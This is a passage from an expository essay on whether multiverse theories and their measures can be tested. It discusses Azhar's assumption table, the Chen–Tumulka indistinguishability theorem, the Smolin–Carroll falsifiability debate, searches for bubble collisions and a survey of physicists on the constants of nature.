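| Total matches ours, altered curves | typical | untypical |
| Weighted by observers | typical, if the amounts are independent | typical or untypical, if they are correlated |

Every row of the table offers a way to predict that dark matter consists of one dominant kind, and a way to predict two equal kinds. Azhar concludes that if different assumptions also lead to the same predictions in realistic theories, our observations alone can't confirm any single set of assumptions.

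The models overstate the problem in some respects. Azhar made up the distributions, and he acknowledges that a real theory should fix the distribution, apart from the ambiguity in the measure, so the second and third rows would not both be available. The table also compares only the headline predictions, and detailed measurements can help separate distributions whose headline predictions agree. If two kinds follow bell curves, the chance that one outweighs the other by at least three to one is about 8% if they are independent and about 1% if they have a correlation of 0.5. Both distributions "predict" an even split, but an observed split of exactly three to one would favour independence by about 3.4 to one, and a more uneven split would favour it by more. Azhar adds that Bayesian priors over the sets of assumptions might separate those that the data can't.

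### What no observation could reveal

Some of the evidence for hidden facts comes from theorems. The philosopher John Manchak proved that, in general relativity, every spacetime in a certain class has a physically different counterpart that observers in the original couldn't tell apart from their own. He constructs the counterpart by cutting and pasting pieces of spacetime, and some philosophers object that the result isn't physically reasonable.

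Chen and Tumulka prove a stronger result about the quantum state of the universe. In quantum mechanics we can picture a system's state as an arrow of length 1 in an abstract space. The state determines the probability of every result of every experiment. Chen and Tumulka suppose that a law confines the universe's initial state to one part of this space, H₀, which contains the states compatible with a low-entropy beginning. The dimension d of H₀ is the number of mutually perpendicular directions in it. They illustrate the theorem with d = 10^(10^80), since the universe has about 10^80 particles. The tips of the arrows in H₀ form a sphere, and the measure gives equal weight to equal areas of it.

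Take any experiment and any one of its possible results. Each state in H₀ gives that result some probability, and we can average these probabilities over all the states. The theorem is that for all but a fraction ε of the states, the probability differs from the average by at most

1 / √(εd)

If ε is 10^-200, the level at which Borel thought we could ignore an event, the difference is smaller than 10^(-10^79).

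The enormous dimension is essential. A single particle whose spin can be up or down has a two-dimensional state space, and 10% of its states give "up" a probability of 90% or more. With many such particles, nearly every joint state gives "up" a probability close to 50% for any one of them. Most joint states are entangled, meaning the particles don't have separate states.

Nearly all the states in H₀ give almost the same probability to a result we observe, so the result hardly favours any of them over the others. Someone who starts with an even spread of confidence over H₀ ends with almost exactly the same spread. This could fail for a sufficiently improbable result, but Chen and Tumulka show that the probability threshold can be as low as 10^(-10^31). All the computers in the world store about 10^26 bytes, which is too little to record enough different outcomes for ones that improbable to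 have any real chance of turning up.

For almost any two states, some experiment would distinguish them nearly perfectly, but we would need to know at least one of the states already to choose that experiment. An experiment chosen without this knowledge fails for nearly all pairs. Even if the dimension d were only 10^100, a given result could distinguish at most about 3 in 10^99 of the pairs with a reliability of 50% or better. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because the records of all the repetitions belong to the same universe. If we had far more than d² copies of the universe in the same state, we could work out what the state was. Peirce's bag of universes would also solve this problem if it held a very large number of them.

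The theorem assumes that the theory is correct, that H₀ has a finite but huge dimension, and that the actual state is typical of H₀. It requires no assumptions about chaos or about how observers interact with what they observe. No similar theorem holds in classical mechanics, where an exact state gives each result a probability of 0 or 1, so observing a result can rule out half the states at once.

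The theorem doesn't cover evidence about H₀ itself. Observations could convince us that the initial state belongs to a different space, which Chen and Tumulka would count as evidence against the theory. If anything, the theorem makes H₀ easier to test, because H₀ determines nearly all the predictions without the hidden details of the state.

It also shows that an untestable measure can be harmless. If we replaced the uniform measure on H₀ with a somewhat different one that still gave the exceptional states a negligible size, the predictions would be practically the same, so we couldn't determine by observation which measure was right. The choice between cutoffs in eternal inflation does matter, because different cutoffs can lead to very different predictions.

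### The dispute over falsifiability

Smolin argues that an untestable multiverse isn't science. He relies on Karl Popper's criterion that a scientific theory must make a definite prediction about an experiment we can perform, so that a contrary result would show that at least one of its premises is wrong. If a theory holds that the constants vary at random across a multiverse and ours are rare, some universe will have any property we discover in our own, so no discovery contradicts the theory. Smolin thinks such a theory can't even make a statistical prediction, because it already implies that our universe is improbable in some respects. He worries that experts would then disagree forever, with no evidence to bring them together. George Ellis and Joseph Silk also defended testability in a 2014 *Nature* article.

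The argument about statistical predictions goes too far. A theory can allow for some known improbable properties and still make others improbable enough to count against it. The proper-time cutoff failed this way because it made our 2.73-kelvin sky almost impossible. Smolin is right if the theory has no measure, because "at random" then has no definite meaning.

Carroll replies that falsifiability comes in degrees, and distinguishes five levels:

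1. No imaginable observation could contradict the theory.
2. We can imagine a test, but we could never carry it out. Looking beyond our cosmic horizon is an example.
3. The laws of physics allow a test, but it is hopelessly impractical, like building a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy.
4. We can test the theory for some values of its parameters only.
5. We can do a decisive test.

He places the general idea of a multiverse at level 2 and some particular models at level 4. Only theories at level 1 make no claim about the world, and any of the others could be true. Whether a multiverse exists also affects what physicists should look for. If Λ varies from place to place, there is little point in searching for a mechanism that fixes it everywhere. Carroll thinks it would be unscientific to rule out a multiverse in advance. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with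 Cosmology* (2014) adds that the multiverse is a prediction of theories that we can in principle falsify, rather than a theory itself.

These replies support the existence of other universes better than they support any measure over them. General relativity and a long-lived vacuum may imply that bubble universes form, but they don't imply a cutoff. Carroll concedes that even if there is a correct measure, it is hard to imagine an experiment that would reveal it. He expects physicists to judge a proposed measure by how well it fits with other theories, probably including a future theory of quantum gravity, and doubts that this could be conclusive. He can imagine that our confidence in the multiverse will still be between 20% and 80% in a hundred years.

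Smolin doesn't reject every multiverse theory. He thinks one is testable if it makes some property common among its life-bearing universes that would be rare among life-bearing universes generated at random, and if we can look for that property but don't yet know whether our universe has it. He doubts that eternal inflation meets these conditions for the properties of ordinary particles. Bubbles form at energies so high that the masses of light particles make no difference, so those masses should vary among bubbles as if at random.

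Smolin's own proposal is cosmological natural selection, in which black holes give birth to new universes whose constants differ slightly from the parent's. Universes that make many black holes have the most descendants, so a small change to the constants of a typical universe should reduce the number of black holes. Smolin first predicted from this that no neutron star would be heavier than about 1.6 times the Sun, since a low limit lets more collapsing stars become black holes. He later raised the figure to about 2, and astronomers have since measured one at about 2.1. Observations within our single universe have therefore provided evidence against a multiverse theory. The revised limit also illustrates the problem of testing assumptions together, because the prediction depended on the physics of dense matter as well as on the distribution of universes.

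### Searching for collisions with other bubbles

The closest we could come to observing another universe is finding the mark of a collision with one. If another bubble universe formed close enough to ours, the two would have collided as they grew. The impact could have left a circular patch in the microwave background, slightly hotter or colder than its surroundings. The number of patches depends on how often bubbles form, and nobody knows that rate.

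In 2011, Stephen Feeney and colleagues reported that seven years of data from the WMAP satellite gave no reason to add collisions to the standard model of cosmology. They concluded with 68% confidence that the average number of detectable collisions on the whole sky is below 1.6. Searches like theirs are why Carroll places such models at level 4. If a model predicts an average of three detectable collisions, the chance of seeing none is e^(-3), or about 5%, so we can begin to exclude models with high rates. We can't exclude models with low rates this way, or models in which inflation inside our bubble lasted long enough to stretch the marks beyond our view.

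A clear detection of a bubble collision would be a major discovery, and several would let us estimate how often bubbles form next to ours. That estimate would be something like a frequency, so it would partly answer Peirce, though the sample would include only our neighbours. We still wouldn't know how to compare the infinite numbers of different kinds of bubble, which is what a cutoff is for. Cutoffs that give the same predictions about collisions could still give different predictions about everything else.

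### Testing a measure together with a theory

Srednicki and Hartle accept that we can't test a measure by itself and can test it only as part of a framework that includes a xerographic distribution. Page likewise holds that observations can test a multiverse theory that includes a measure for observations.

Carroll's examples from astronomy show that this is normal. When the outer planets deviated from their predicted paths, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity, proposed another planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury deviated from its path, they again proposed another planet, but this time Newton's theory was wrong, and general relativity replaced it.

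But astronomers could search for Neptune with a telescope, which let them check the extra assumption independently of the orbits it was meant to explain. Scientists usually confirm what a new theory postulates by finding independent ways of reaching it. Azhar and Butterfield ask whether the early universe is too hard to observe for this to work, and credit the philosopher Chris Smeenk with a careful discussion of the question. Nobody has a second way to reach a measure over universes. Without one, when a set of assumptions fails, we can change whichever part we like, and we can't tell whether we changed the right one. Smeenk is also pessimistic about multiverse predictions because he thinks problems would remain even if there were a unique measure.

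A measure might be more secure if it were part of the laws of physics, because we expect laws to be simple. Chen and Tumulka say that if the choice of H₀ is a law, we shouldn't adjust it in complicated ways to match random-looking features of the world such as the shape of Ireland. Carroll compares general relativity with a rival that is identical except that gravity becomes repulsive in 2100. Both fit all our data equally well, but sensible scientists prefer general relativity because it is simpler. Simplicity can therefore settle some cases like Azhar's that the data can't. It helps much less with cutoffs, because the scale-factor cutoff and the causal patch are both fairly simple.

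In one case, a law could remove the need for a measure. Physicists can define a single "mixed" state that blends all the states in H₀ evenly. Chen and Tumulka prove that typical states are observationally indistinguishable from it, and suggest that this may be a reason to think the universe is in the mixed state. If a law required that, there would be only one possible initial state, so there would be no undetectable differences between possible states and no question about which are typical. This option isn't available for the constants or for bubble universes, where different values make an observable difference.

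### What physicists say about the constants

Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025), in *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*, asked physicists at an August 2024 conference what explains the values of the constants and the apparent coincidences that allow life. Of the 151 registered participants, 85 returned the survey, and 79 gave a single answer to this question.

| Answer | Votes | Share |
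|---|---|---|
| Brute facts, or no further explanation needed | 26 | 33% |
| Anthropic selection in a multiverse | 19 | 24% |
| A Darwinian process in the cosmos | 8 | 10% |
| The constants have their values by necessity | 7 | 9% |
| An intelligent designer | 2 | 3% |
| Other | 7 | 9% |
| No opinion | 10 | 13% |

Brute fact was also the most popular answer in a survey of philosophers, at 32%, but anthropic selection came only fourth there.

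As Chen and colleagues point out, polling scientists doesn't settle a controversy. Their respondents were also volunteers at a single conference on black holes, and nobody asked them about measures. A physicist who answers that the constants are brute facts can do without a measure, but one who answers that anthropic selection explains them needs a measure to work out which values observers should expect to see.
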